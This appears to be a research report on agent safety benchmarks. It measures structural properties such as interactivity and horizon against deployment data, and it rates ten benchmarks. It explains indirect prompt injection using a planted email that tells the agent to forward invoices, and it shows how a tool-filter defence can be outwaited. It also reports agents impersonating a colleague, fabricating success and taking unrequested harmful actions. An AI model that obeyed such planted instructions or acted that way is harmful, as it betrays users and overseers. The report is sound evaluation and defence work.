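# What Agent Safety Benchmarks Leave Out: Structural Properties of Real Deployments

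## Agents, benchmarks and the five structural properties

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, over several steps. It might search a mailbox, edit a file, run a program or book a flight. Because these actions affect things people care about, developers and outside researchers test agents for safety, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding which behaviour counts as unsafe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026.

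Agents working in a company's code or a person's accounts face conditions that many agent safety benchmarks leave out. Five of these conditions are structural: interactivity, dependency depth, side effects, horizon length and environment feedback. They concern how a task and its surroundings are built rather than its subject matter, so a test about medical records and a test about holiday bookings can be alike on all five.

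### The agent loop

The model in an agent produces text, and software called the harness turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

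A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Its trajectory is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did. The environment is everything the agent can read or change during the run, including other people and agents.

The harness also sets limits. Codex adds a message to the prompt that lists the folders the agent may write to and the situations in which it must ask for permission. Every model also has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in once it passes a threshold. This is known as context compaction. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must have: the loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience.

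Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness working together, so any score belongs to that combination. (An evaluation harness is the separate infrastructure that runs the tests and grades them.) *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. There is no obvious reason to expect a safety score to stay the same when the harness changes.

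### The parts of a safety benchmark

A benchmark has a task, an environment, a source of pressure, a scorer and a reported rate.

The task is an instruction with criteria for success. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. The environment can range from scripted replies to live websites. Most tests use a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent from affecting real systems.

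The source of pressure is whatever makes unsafe behaviour likely. It may be a user's harmful request, an incentive to break a rule (as when an agent can reach a sales target only by ignoring a legal limit), or a tendency of the model itself, such as resisting shutdown. Li and colleagues also count pressure that arises when several agents interact.

The remaining source is prompt injection. In the agent's loop, tool output enters the same prompt as the user's request, so an attacker who controls something the agent will read can put instructions there. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward all invoices to an outside address. An agent with a tool for sending mail can follow that instruction on its next round, and the user may not notice. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the agent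 directly. Web pages, documents, database records, images, tool descriptions and messages from other agents can all carry such instructions.

The scorer decides whether a run was unsafe, either from the trajectory or from the state of the environment afterwards. The two can conflict. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Scorers also differ in reliability. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, had two language models sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour such as "retry loop" or "drift". The models agreed on 67% of runs, compared with 94% when they checked each final answer against a known correct one.

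Finally, the unsafe rate is the share of runs in which the scorer found unsafe behaviour. An agent that refuses every request scores zero, the best possible score. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, prefer the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule. An agent that refuses everything also scores zero on this measure, where zero is the worst possible score.

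### Defining and coding the five properties

These labels are only useful if two people apply them in the same way, which is hard to achieve. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used instances of a language model to annotate failed runs. In a pilot, the annotators disagreed about the kind of fault until they had a short decision tree. The levels below therefore depend on facts that a coder can check in the test's specification or in a competent reference run. A task gets the highest level whose conditions it fully meets.

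| Property | 0: absent | 1: partial | 2: deployment-like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactivity: how far others can speak or act during the run | Nobody but the agent acts after the first instruction | Another party takes part, but only when the agent addresses it or ends its turn | At least one other party can act on its own schedule while the agent works |
| Dependency depth: the longest chain of steps in which each relies on the result of the one before | The agent can choose every action before reading any result | Two to four turns must happen in sequence | Five or more turns must happen in sequence |
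| Side effects: changes the task did not call for | Actions change nothing, or only what the task names | The agent can change other things, but each stands alone | Changes can spread to linked records or reach people outside the task |
| Horizon length: how long the run or series of runs lasts | Ten actions or fewer | More than ten actions, in one session and one context window | The run outgrows the context window or continues over several sessions |
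| Environment feedback: what comes back after an action | Every action returns success or a fixed reply | Some actions fail, with a clear error | Some results are also late, partial or misleading, and can pass for success |

The cut-offs at five turns and ten actions are conventions, and a coder could defend others.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of office tasks called SABench, offers an exact definition of side effects. It defines collateral damage as *W* ∖ (*A* ∪ *B*), where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A* is the set the user authorised, and *B* is a small allowance for bookkeeping. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent also cancels the series, cancelling the series is collateral damage. The definition identifies changes made without permission but doesn't measure how much harm they caused. A benchmark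 also detects these changes only if its scorer looks for them. An environment may contain many things an agent could damage while the scorer checks only that the requested meeting is gone, so a coder should record what the scorer examines as well as the level.

Environment feedback is the property test builders most easily get wrong by accident. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of an office application and found that tools simulated from documentation alone tend to return generic error messages where the real server would return specific codes. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a sandbox that ignored misspelled field names, so a query meant to filter a database returned all of it, and the agent continued as if the filter had worked. Such a fault should not earn a test level 2, which is for misleading results that the designers included deliberately and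 can account for.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four deployment conditions that benchmarks under-emphasise: partial observability, changing environments, noisy inputs, and changes to the agent, such as a mid-task model update. Changing environments and noisy inputs overlap with interactivity and feedback, but none of the five properties covers a model update.

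### Horizon is not depth, and interactivity is not feedback

Renaming 200 files takes 200 operations, but an agent can do them all in one turn with a script. Finding out why a server will not start may take eight commands, each of which depends on the output of the one before. The server task is therefore deeper, even though it involves fewer operations.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured this distinction in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* Ideally, they would find the fewest turns that are enough to complete a task from any of the starting states the agent cannot tell apart in advance. To estimate this, they told two models their turn limit, stopped them when they reached it, and recorded the smallest of eight limits, from 1 to 80, at which either model passed. In four collections of machine-generated terminal tasks, 94% of the solved tasks could be passed within three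 turns. TMax's makers report an average length of 16.3 turns for their collection, one of the four, but its median solved task needed only one turn, so the model could issue every command before reading any output.

The extra turns mostly reflected the models' habits. On 105 solved tasks from two human-curated sets, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after Huang and colleagues controlled for the amount of work (a rank correlation of −0.31). The number of turns a model took had no relation to pass rates once they controlled for depth. These results concern capability, not safety, and the method gives no estimate for a task that neither model can solve. Still, the results are good evidence that depth and the number of turns differ in practice.

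Agents that wander also make a task's horizon look longer than it is. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a repository was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for 81 turns. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes and made two changes to the outside world. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, since repeated failure can stretch twenty operations into eighty, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Coders should therefore judge horizon length from a competent run.

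One way to distinguish interactivity from feedback is to ask whether the event would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A colleague's new email would have arrived anyway, so it counts as interactivity, while a "permission denied" message is feedback because it exists only because the agent tried something. Answers to the agent's questions are a borderline case. They come only after the agent acts, but they count as interactivity at level 1 because another party decides what they contain.

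Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) write in *Gaia2* that most agent benchmarks are synchronous, meaning that the environment changes only when the agent acts. In their benchmark, set in a simulated smartphone, time passes and messages can arrive while the model composes its reply. The Noise part of Gaia2 mixes random tool failures with incoming spam, so a lower score there could come from feedback, interactivity or both.

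Instructions that an attacker plants in a web page before the run add no interactivity, because the attacker does not act during the run. The planted text should not count towards feedback either. It is already recorded as the source of pressure, and if it also counted as feedback, every prompt-injection test would reach level 2.

### A working day and a mock test

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing service to a new version of a payment library, and lets it work in the shared repository from nine to five.

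At eleven a colleague merges a change to the same module, and in the afternoon a reviewer objects to the agent's approach. Neither waits for the agent's turn, so interactivity is 2. The agent runs the tests, fixes the first failure and finds another that it had hidden. This happens well over five times, so dependency depth is 2. Side effects are 2 because each push notifies other people and a migration script alters a staging database that another team relies on. Restricting the agent's shell would not be enough to prevent changes like that one. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. By early afternoon the conversation has outgrown the context window and the harness has compacted it, so horizon length is 2. Feedback is also 2, because a log is cut off just before the error and a deployment command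 reports success while the old version keeps running.

Another example is a test with one prompt and two mock tools. The user asks for a summary of the latest email. The reading tool returns a fixed message containing an injected instruction to forward the email to an outside address, and the sending tool replies "sent" whatever the agent does. The scorer marks the run unsafe if the agent calls the sending tool with that address. Interactivity, horizon length and feedback are 0, and side effects are 0 because there is no mailbox to alter. Dependency depth is 1 because the agent has to read the message before it can follow the injected instruction.

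The mock test is easy to run and repeat, and when an agent fails it, there is little doubt why. It is a reasonable way to check whether a model follows a planted instruction. But a low unsafe rate on it is no evidence of whether the billing agent will overwrite a colleague's work, or whether it will still follow "do not touch the staging database" after its harness has compacted the conversation.

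### What "missing" can mean

Some properties, or parts of them, appear in no benchmark. In a search that ended in March 2026, Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction during context compaction, although they cite a real incident in which this happened. One author first assigned risks to benchmarks, and the language models that reviewed the assignments could see the existing answers, so Li and colleagues warn that the high agreement probably overstates reliability.

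Other features are present but rare. Only 5 of the 40 benchmarks run agents with real tools in containers or on live systems. The evidence on such features comes from a few domains and may not generalise.

A benchmark can't measure a property's effect if the property never varies across its tasks. If every task includes misleading tool output, an unsafe rate of 30% doesn't show how much the misleading output contributed. Comparing the result with that of another benchmark rarely helps, because the two will also differ in their tasks, harnesses and scorers. Measuring the effect requires varying the property while holding everything else fixed. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) does this for tool failures, rejecting calls at random with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. SABench varies how the objects in an office environment are connected. Unauthorised changes occurred in 22.1% of runs where the target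 belonged to a series or thread, against 9.4% where it stood alone, but this is only an association because the tasks in the two groups differ in other ways. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) comes closer to isolating a cause, because it keeps the agent's harness fixed and changes only how faithful the tool results are. Agents given persistently misleading results performed worse than the same agents with no tool feedback.

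## How agents are deployed in practice

The coding agent that spends a day migrating a billing service reaches level 2 on all five properties, but it is an invented example. To fault a benchmark for leaving out a condition, we need to know how often real agents encounter it. The evidence comes from coding agent logs, a survey of people who build agents, tool download counts, and companies' published product documents. Most of it dates from late 2025 and 2026.

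### How long agents work

Anthropic has the largest set of logs, from its coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns in these logs lasted. A turn here is the work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops, so it can include many rounds of the agent loop. (In the coding scheme for dependency depth, a turn is a single round.) The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

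University researchers later found a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn in this data lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

A session usually contains many turns. SWE-chat's totals average about 13 user prompts and 110 tool calls per session, although a few very long sessions could account for much of that average. In another Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. An agent that stops every half minute can still spend much of the working week on one person's projects.

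Outside coding, agents seem to work with less autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial with real users, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automated checks on the results.

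Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025 and recruited participants largely through their own professional networks. They present the results as evidence of how teams think about deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Approval and interruption

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each action or, with auto-approve on, act without asking. Anthropic found that newer users chose full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

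Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. The two studies cover different groups of users and may also count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions the agent asks in ordinary text.

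Approval is also weaker protection than it sounds, because people seem to read plans but approve individual commands with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Similarly, in SWE-chat, the tool call that ends Claude Code's planning makes up 0.1% of all calls but is the last call before 14.7% of interruptions.

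Anthropic tested whether users catch dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default on several of its plans. Anthropic published these figures while arguing for that change, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, a benchmark that simulates a user who carefully reviews every command will probably overstate how often users catch dangerous ones.

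### Tools, permissions and reversibility

More than 45% of the tool calls in SWE-chat are shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's account can. Agents also commonly get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools that give open-ended access, such as control of a web browser, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of use. Downloads count installations rather than calls, so some of this growth may reflect developers trying tools out.

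Users of coding agents often loosen the agents' permissions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were stricter. Some gave their agents read-only access, so an agent investigating a system failure writes a bug report and an engineer makes the repair. Others gave the agent the same access as the employee using it. But an agent with read-only access may still reveal confidential data, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieve such data.

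Anthropic used its model Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's API. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% as having some human involvement. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic checked these labels by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower.

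Even a small share of irreversible calls can matter over a long run. If these calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. They surely aren't spread evenly, because an agent that writes to customers will make them far more often than one that tidies text files. Anthropic could not link separate calls into runs, so the sample doesn't show how many runs contain an irreversible step.

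### Agents that use other agents

In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work and reports back. *Codified Context* (2026) covers one software project over 70 days. In 283 sessions, 2,801 human prompts led to 1,197 agent invocations and 16,522 autonomous agent turns, or about six turns per prompt.

Pan and colleagues found that 59% of deployed agents use more than one model, but only 22 respondents answered that question. Using several models doesn't necessarily mean using several agents, since some teams send easy subtasks to a cheaper model. These figures all concern agents that work for the same user, so we can learn little from them about how often an agent meets one that belongs to somebody else.

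### What developers disclose about safety testing

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications with agent tools, 13 platforms on which businesses build agents, and 5 browser agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public sources and invited the companies to correct the entries. Four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents.

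No published results from internal safety tests were found for 25 of the 30 agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on a system's capabilities and risks) that covered the agent and not just the model inside it.

The figures for outside testing do not add up. Staufer and colleagues report that 23 agents have no information about third-party tests and 3 have documented tests, which leaves 4 of the 30 agents unaccounted for. Their case study of ChatGPT Agent also counts two agent-specific system cards, while the main findings list four. The paper best supports the claim that outside testing was publicly documented for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Other companies may have commissioned tests without publishing them.

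The Index also shows that some products give people little chance to step in. Users cannot easily redirect two of the five browser agents mid-task. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works with no person involved. This seems at odds with the tight supervision that Pan and colleagues describe, though the Index records what a product allows and the survey records what teams say they do. Nine of the 30 agents have documented sandboxing, and four that act autonomously have no documented way to stop them.

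Most of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, often inside a harness built by a different company from the model's developer. A buyer may therefore find a safety report for the model but none for the product, and has to guess whether the model's results apply to the product.

### Whether the harness changes the safety score

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this on six models: Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Llama 4 Maverick (Meta), DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) and Mistral Large 2 (Mistral). Each model answered the same 2,617 questions in four configurations, which produced 62,808 scored answers. The questions came from benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, refusal, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes).

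In the simplest configuration, the model received the question directly, and 72.8% of its answers counted as safe. A loop that made the model reason in up to five rounds scored 72.1%. Adding a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the draft answer, gave 72.2%. The fourth configuration, map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, work on each separately and combine the results. It scored 65.5%, which is 7.3 percentage points lower than the simplest configuration.

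The models behind that average differed widely. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 15.6 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 15.1, but raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 0.9. On sycophancy alone, its effect ranged from 16.8 points worse for Opus to 18.8 points better for Llama.

Much of the drop came from the test format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce almost never passed the answer options to the calls that worked on the parts. When Gringras passed the options along, 40% to 89% of the loss disappeared. In a follow-up with 220 matched questions and five models, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised safety scores by 5.7 to 19.6 points on three benchmarks. On the bias benchmark, the score rose from 83.0% to 99.2%, mainly because models could answer that the passage did not contain enough information. Within either format, map-reduce typically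 changed the score by less than two points, although 60 to 90 questions per benchmark is a small sample for ruling out modest effects.

Gringras registered predictions before collecting the data, and several failed:

- Harnesses were supposed to make models choose "unknown" more often on bias questions. With the critic the rate was 80.0%, against 78.9% without, a difference that chance could explain.
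- The critic was supposed to make models refuse more harmless requests. Refusals went from 16.1% to 13.9%, the opposite direction, though again within the range of chance.
- Truthfulness was supposed to stay the same. It fell from 83.1% to 63.6% under map-reduce and rose to 87.4% with the critic.

The critic reduced sycophancy as predicted, an improvement of 2.1 points. The prediction that safety would fall as the harness grew more complex also passed its registered test, but safety stayed level across the first three configurations and dropped only at the fourth.

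None of these harnesses had tools, although the registered plan gave the reasoning loop a calculator, a search function and a scratchpad. The study therefore shows that a harness can change how a model answers questions, but it did not test how a harness affects a model that takes actions.

Anthropic's account of auto mode includes a smaller comparison that does involve action. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex gave it full access, and 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. Anthropic was paying for a test of a competitor, and the attackers had refined their attacks against a Claude model, but neither fact explains the gap between two settings of the same OpenAI product. The permission layer alone cut successful attacks by more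 than two thirds here, so a score for the model without that layer would not apply to the model with it.

### Gaps in the usage data

Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which studies its own products and uses its own model to classify what happened. SWE-chat is independent of Anthropic, but 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code and about 16% come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. If a developer abandons a session's output entirely, the log never reaches the dataset, so the failures that annoyed people most may be missing. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a larger collection of 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of them come from SWE-chat, so its results are only partly independent of that dataset.

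Coding is the dominant use in most of the counts. It accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and software tools account for 90% of MCP downloads in Stein's data. But the share depends heavily on what is counted. A coding task can take hundreds of calls, so a sample of calls contains more coding than a sample of deployments would. When Pan and colleagues asked builders about their fields, allowing more than one answer, 48% named technology and 44% named finance and banking. Stein also cites usage data for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, in which about 30% of queries concerned computing or mathematical work.

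The logs record what the agent did and how the user reacted, but seldom whether a customer or colleague was harmed later. The closest data come from Anthropic, on sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Because these sessions were flagged, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues measured harm indirectly, using a code scanner. It found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in commits that agents wrote almost entirely, compared with 0.12 in commits that people wrote. It is unknown whether anyone exploited those weaknesses.

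### A deployment profile

The table gives the level of each of the five properties in ordinary use and in demanding use. "Measured" means a study counted the behaviour in real use. "Inferred" means the level follows from related figures or from what the tools allow.

| Property | Ordinary use | Demanding use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactivity | Level 2 in coding: users interrupt about 4% to 9% of turns (measured; Baumann and colleagues, Anthropic). Level 1 where a person only reviews the agent's work at set points (inferred) | Level 2: colleagues and their agents change the same files during the run (inferred) |
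| Dependency depth | Level 1: the agent reads code, then edits it, then builds it (inferred from the order of tool calls) | Level 2: long debugging, where each result determines the next step (inferred) |
| Side effects | Level 1: shell commands can alter files the task did not mention (inferred from the tools in use) | Level 2: emails, shared code and live databases reach other people (inferred). About 0.8% of calls are irreversible (measured, by a model's judgement) |
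| Horizon length | Level 1 in coding: about 110 tool calls per session on average (measured; Baumann and colleagues) | Level 2: work that outgrows the context window or continues over several sessions (inferred). One turn in a thousand lasts over 45 to 55 minutes (measured) |
| Environment feedback | Level 1: 12% of the stops Claude Code makes on its own are to request missing credentials or access (measured; Anthropic) | Level 2: late, partial or misleading results (inferred) |

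The billing agent belongs in the right-hand column, but the share of real agents that also belong there is unknown. A benchmark at level 1 throughout would fit many of the supervised office agents that Pan and colleagues describe fairly well, but it would be a poor fit for a coding agent that runs overnight with its permission checks off.

The evidence is weakest for dependency depth and environment feedback. Huang and colleagues showed that step counts cannot be used to measure depth, and the headline figures from these studies do not include how often tools return failed or misleading results. The gap in feedback data would be fairly easy to narrow, because SWE-chat's logs already contain what each tool returned.

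## Where existing safety benchmarks sit on the five properties

The survey of 40 benchmarks by Li and colleagues is the best starting point for seeing how many safety benchmarks recreate demanding deployments. Its categories only partly overlap with the five properties, so the benchmarks also need to be classified by those properties.

### What the survey counted

Li and colleagues coded each benchmark on six axes:

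| Axis | What it records | The 40 benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | What makes unsafe behaviour likely | Material in the environment 13; other agents 9; incentives or task structure 8; the model's own tendencies 6; a user's harmful request 4 |
| Fidelity | How realistic the environment is | Sandboxed 34; containerised 4; live 1; emulated by a language model 1 |
| Capability | What the agent can do | Fixed tool set 26; open tools, such as a shell 7; planning with lasting memory 6; text only 1 |
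| Scoring | Who or what decides that a run was unsafe | Rules 28; a language model 7; both 4; human-written rubrics 1 |
| Granularity | What the verdict is about | A single action 16; a pattern across scenarios 11; the outcome of a run 10; an underlying disposition 3 |
| Usefulness | Whether the score also reflects useful work | Safety only 24; separate scores 12; one combined score 3; a test for needless refusals 1 |

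"Sandboxed" is used here more narrowly than usual, only for tests whose tools are synthetic or sit behind a structured interface. In a containerised test, the agent uses real tools inside an isolated container. In an emulated test, a language model generates the tools' responses.

The boundaries between these groups are loose. The 34 sandboxed benchmarks include AgentHarm, whose tools are all synthetic, one benchmark that runs on an emulated Android phone, and MCP-SafetyBench, which uses real MCP servers. The survey lists AgentDojo as containerised, but *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes environments made of data objects, such as an inbox and a calendar, which the tools read and edit. These environments contain no real email program or bank. Without AgentDojo, only four of the 40 benchmarks give agents real tools in containers or on live systems: OpenAgentSafety,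 ODCV-Bench, ST-WebAgentBench and WASP.

None of the six axes records how long a run lasts, how many steps depend on earlier results, or what else the agent could damage. The capability axis touches on horizon length through its category for lasting memory. The pressure axis touches on interactivity through its category for other agents, but all nine benchmarks in that category are sandboxed and give agents a fixed tool set. Li and colleagues also found no benchmark designed mainly to test how errors build up across a multi-step plan.

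### Ten benchmarks on the five properties

The table below rates ten benchmarks on the five-property scale. The ratings are new to this report; neither Li and colleagues nor the benchmarks' makers assigned them. They are based on the original papers for AgentDojo and LPS-Bench, and mainly on Li and colleagues' descriptions for the other eight.

Four of the ten appear often in the rest of the literature. AgentHarm has 110 harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud, that each require two to eight tools. AgentDojo combines 97 ordinary office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks to make 629 test cases. InjecAgent gives the model one malicious tool output and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments.

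ToolEmu is the emulated benchmark, and OpenAgentSafety gives agents a real shell, browser and messaging system. ODCV-Bench sets performance targets that give an agent an incentive to break rules. ST-WebAgentBench attaches policies to tasks in business web applications. AgentLAB stages attacks that unfold over many steps, and LPS-Bench (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents plan safely across long sequences of tool calls.

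Levels describe typical tasks. A plus sign means that the published description supports at least that level and leaves a higher one open.

| Benchmark | Interactivity | Dependency depth | Side effects | Horizon length | Environment feedback | What the scorer examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 1 | 1+ | 0 | 0+ | The outcome, as a language model judges it |
| AgentHarm | 0 | 1+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whether the agent completed the harmful task |
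| AgentDojo | 0 | 1+ | 1 | 0+ | 1 | Whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal came about |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whether the agent called the attacker's tool |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0+ | 0+ | 0+ | 0 | 0+ | The agent's behaviour, as a specially trained model judges it |
| OpenAgentSafety | 1 | 1+ | 1+ | 0+ | 1+ | The outcome, by rules and a language model |
| ODCV-Bench | 0 | 1+ | 1+ | 0+ | 1+ | How serious any violation was, as a panel of language models judges it |
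| ST-WebAgentBench | 0+ | 1+ | 1+ | 0+ | 1+ | Whether the agent finished the task within its policies |
| AgentLAB | 1 | 1+ | 0+ | 1+ | 0+ | Whether the attack succeeded |
| LPS-Bench | 0+ | 1+ | 0 | 1 | 0+ | The whole trajectory, as a language model judges it |

No benchmark in the table clearly reaches level 2 on any property, though a plus sign marks cells where one may. AgentLAB is the most likely to reach level 2 on horizon length because some of its attacks corrupt an agent's memory, which persists between interactions. OpenAgentSafety is a good candidate on side effects because its agents can send messages as well as change files. The other plus signs reflect limited documentation. Li and colleagues found that 26 of the 45 resources they examined (the 40 benchmarks and five related ones) did not report basic figures such as the number of tasks or tools.

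Interactivity is the least covered of the five properties. Only OpenAgentSafety and AgentLAB clearly involve another party after the first instruction. Chen and colleagues credit many safety benchmarks with "dynamic interaction" in their comparison, but they use the term for contact with an environment, which can consist only of tools.

LPS-Bench is long but simple in other respects. Each case has its own set of mock tools with prepared replies, which let Chen and colleagues build 570 cases without building an application for each and meant that no agent could harm a real system. However, in one example, a tool for opening web pages returns "Successfully navigated" whatever address the agent enters, even if it contains a typing error. LPS-Bench has a plus sign in the environment feedback column because one of its nine risk types involves acting on out-of-date information.

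The low levels also affect conclusions about defences. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads anything an attacker could have written. An agent that only has to summarise emails, for example, would lose the ability to send them. The filter cut attack success against OpenAI's GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well partly because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attacks required the agent to change something.

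Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the filter fails when an agent can't plan its tools in advance because one result determines what it must do next. The defence therefore gets weaker as dependency depth increases. They also note that if a user gives an agent several tasks without clearing its context, a planted instruction could tell the agent to wait until a later task provides the tool the attacker needs. AgentDojo does not test this, so a company whose agents run all day should not expect the 7.5% to hold for its own deployment.

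Tests of language models that act as judges also commonly use short records. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges can tell safe runs from unsafe ones, using 1,000 trajectories that average nine turns. Trajectories in three earlier collections average five or six turns, whereas an average SWE-chat session has about 110 tool calls. Even on ATBench's fairly short records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 87% of the unsafe runs, but only 69% of the runs it flagged were unsafe.

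Chen and colleagues had better results with a judge that received a written safety criterion for each case. It matched the human verdict on 202 of the 210 trajectories where two annotators agreed. The two studies used different judges and different trajectories, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. Still, a benchmark that uses a language model to score long runs should report how well that judge performs on runs of similar length.

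### Whether realistic environments produce higher unsafe rates

Li and colleagues claim that unsafe rates are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. If so, most published unsafe rates would be too low, since most benchmarks are sandboxed. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, where harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu, where the figure was 23.9%.

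The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, and their percentages measure different things. ToolEmu's 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent tested, whereas OpenAgentSafety's range covers several models and counts only tasks in which a safety problem could arise. However, human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified, so its true rate may be even lower, which would favour Li and colleagues' claim.

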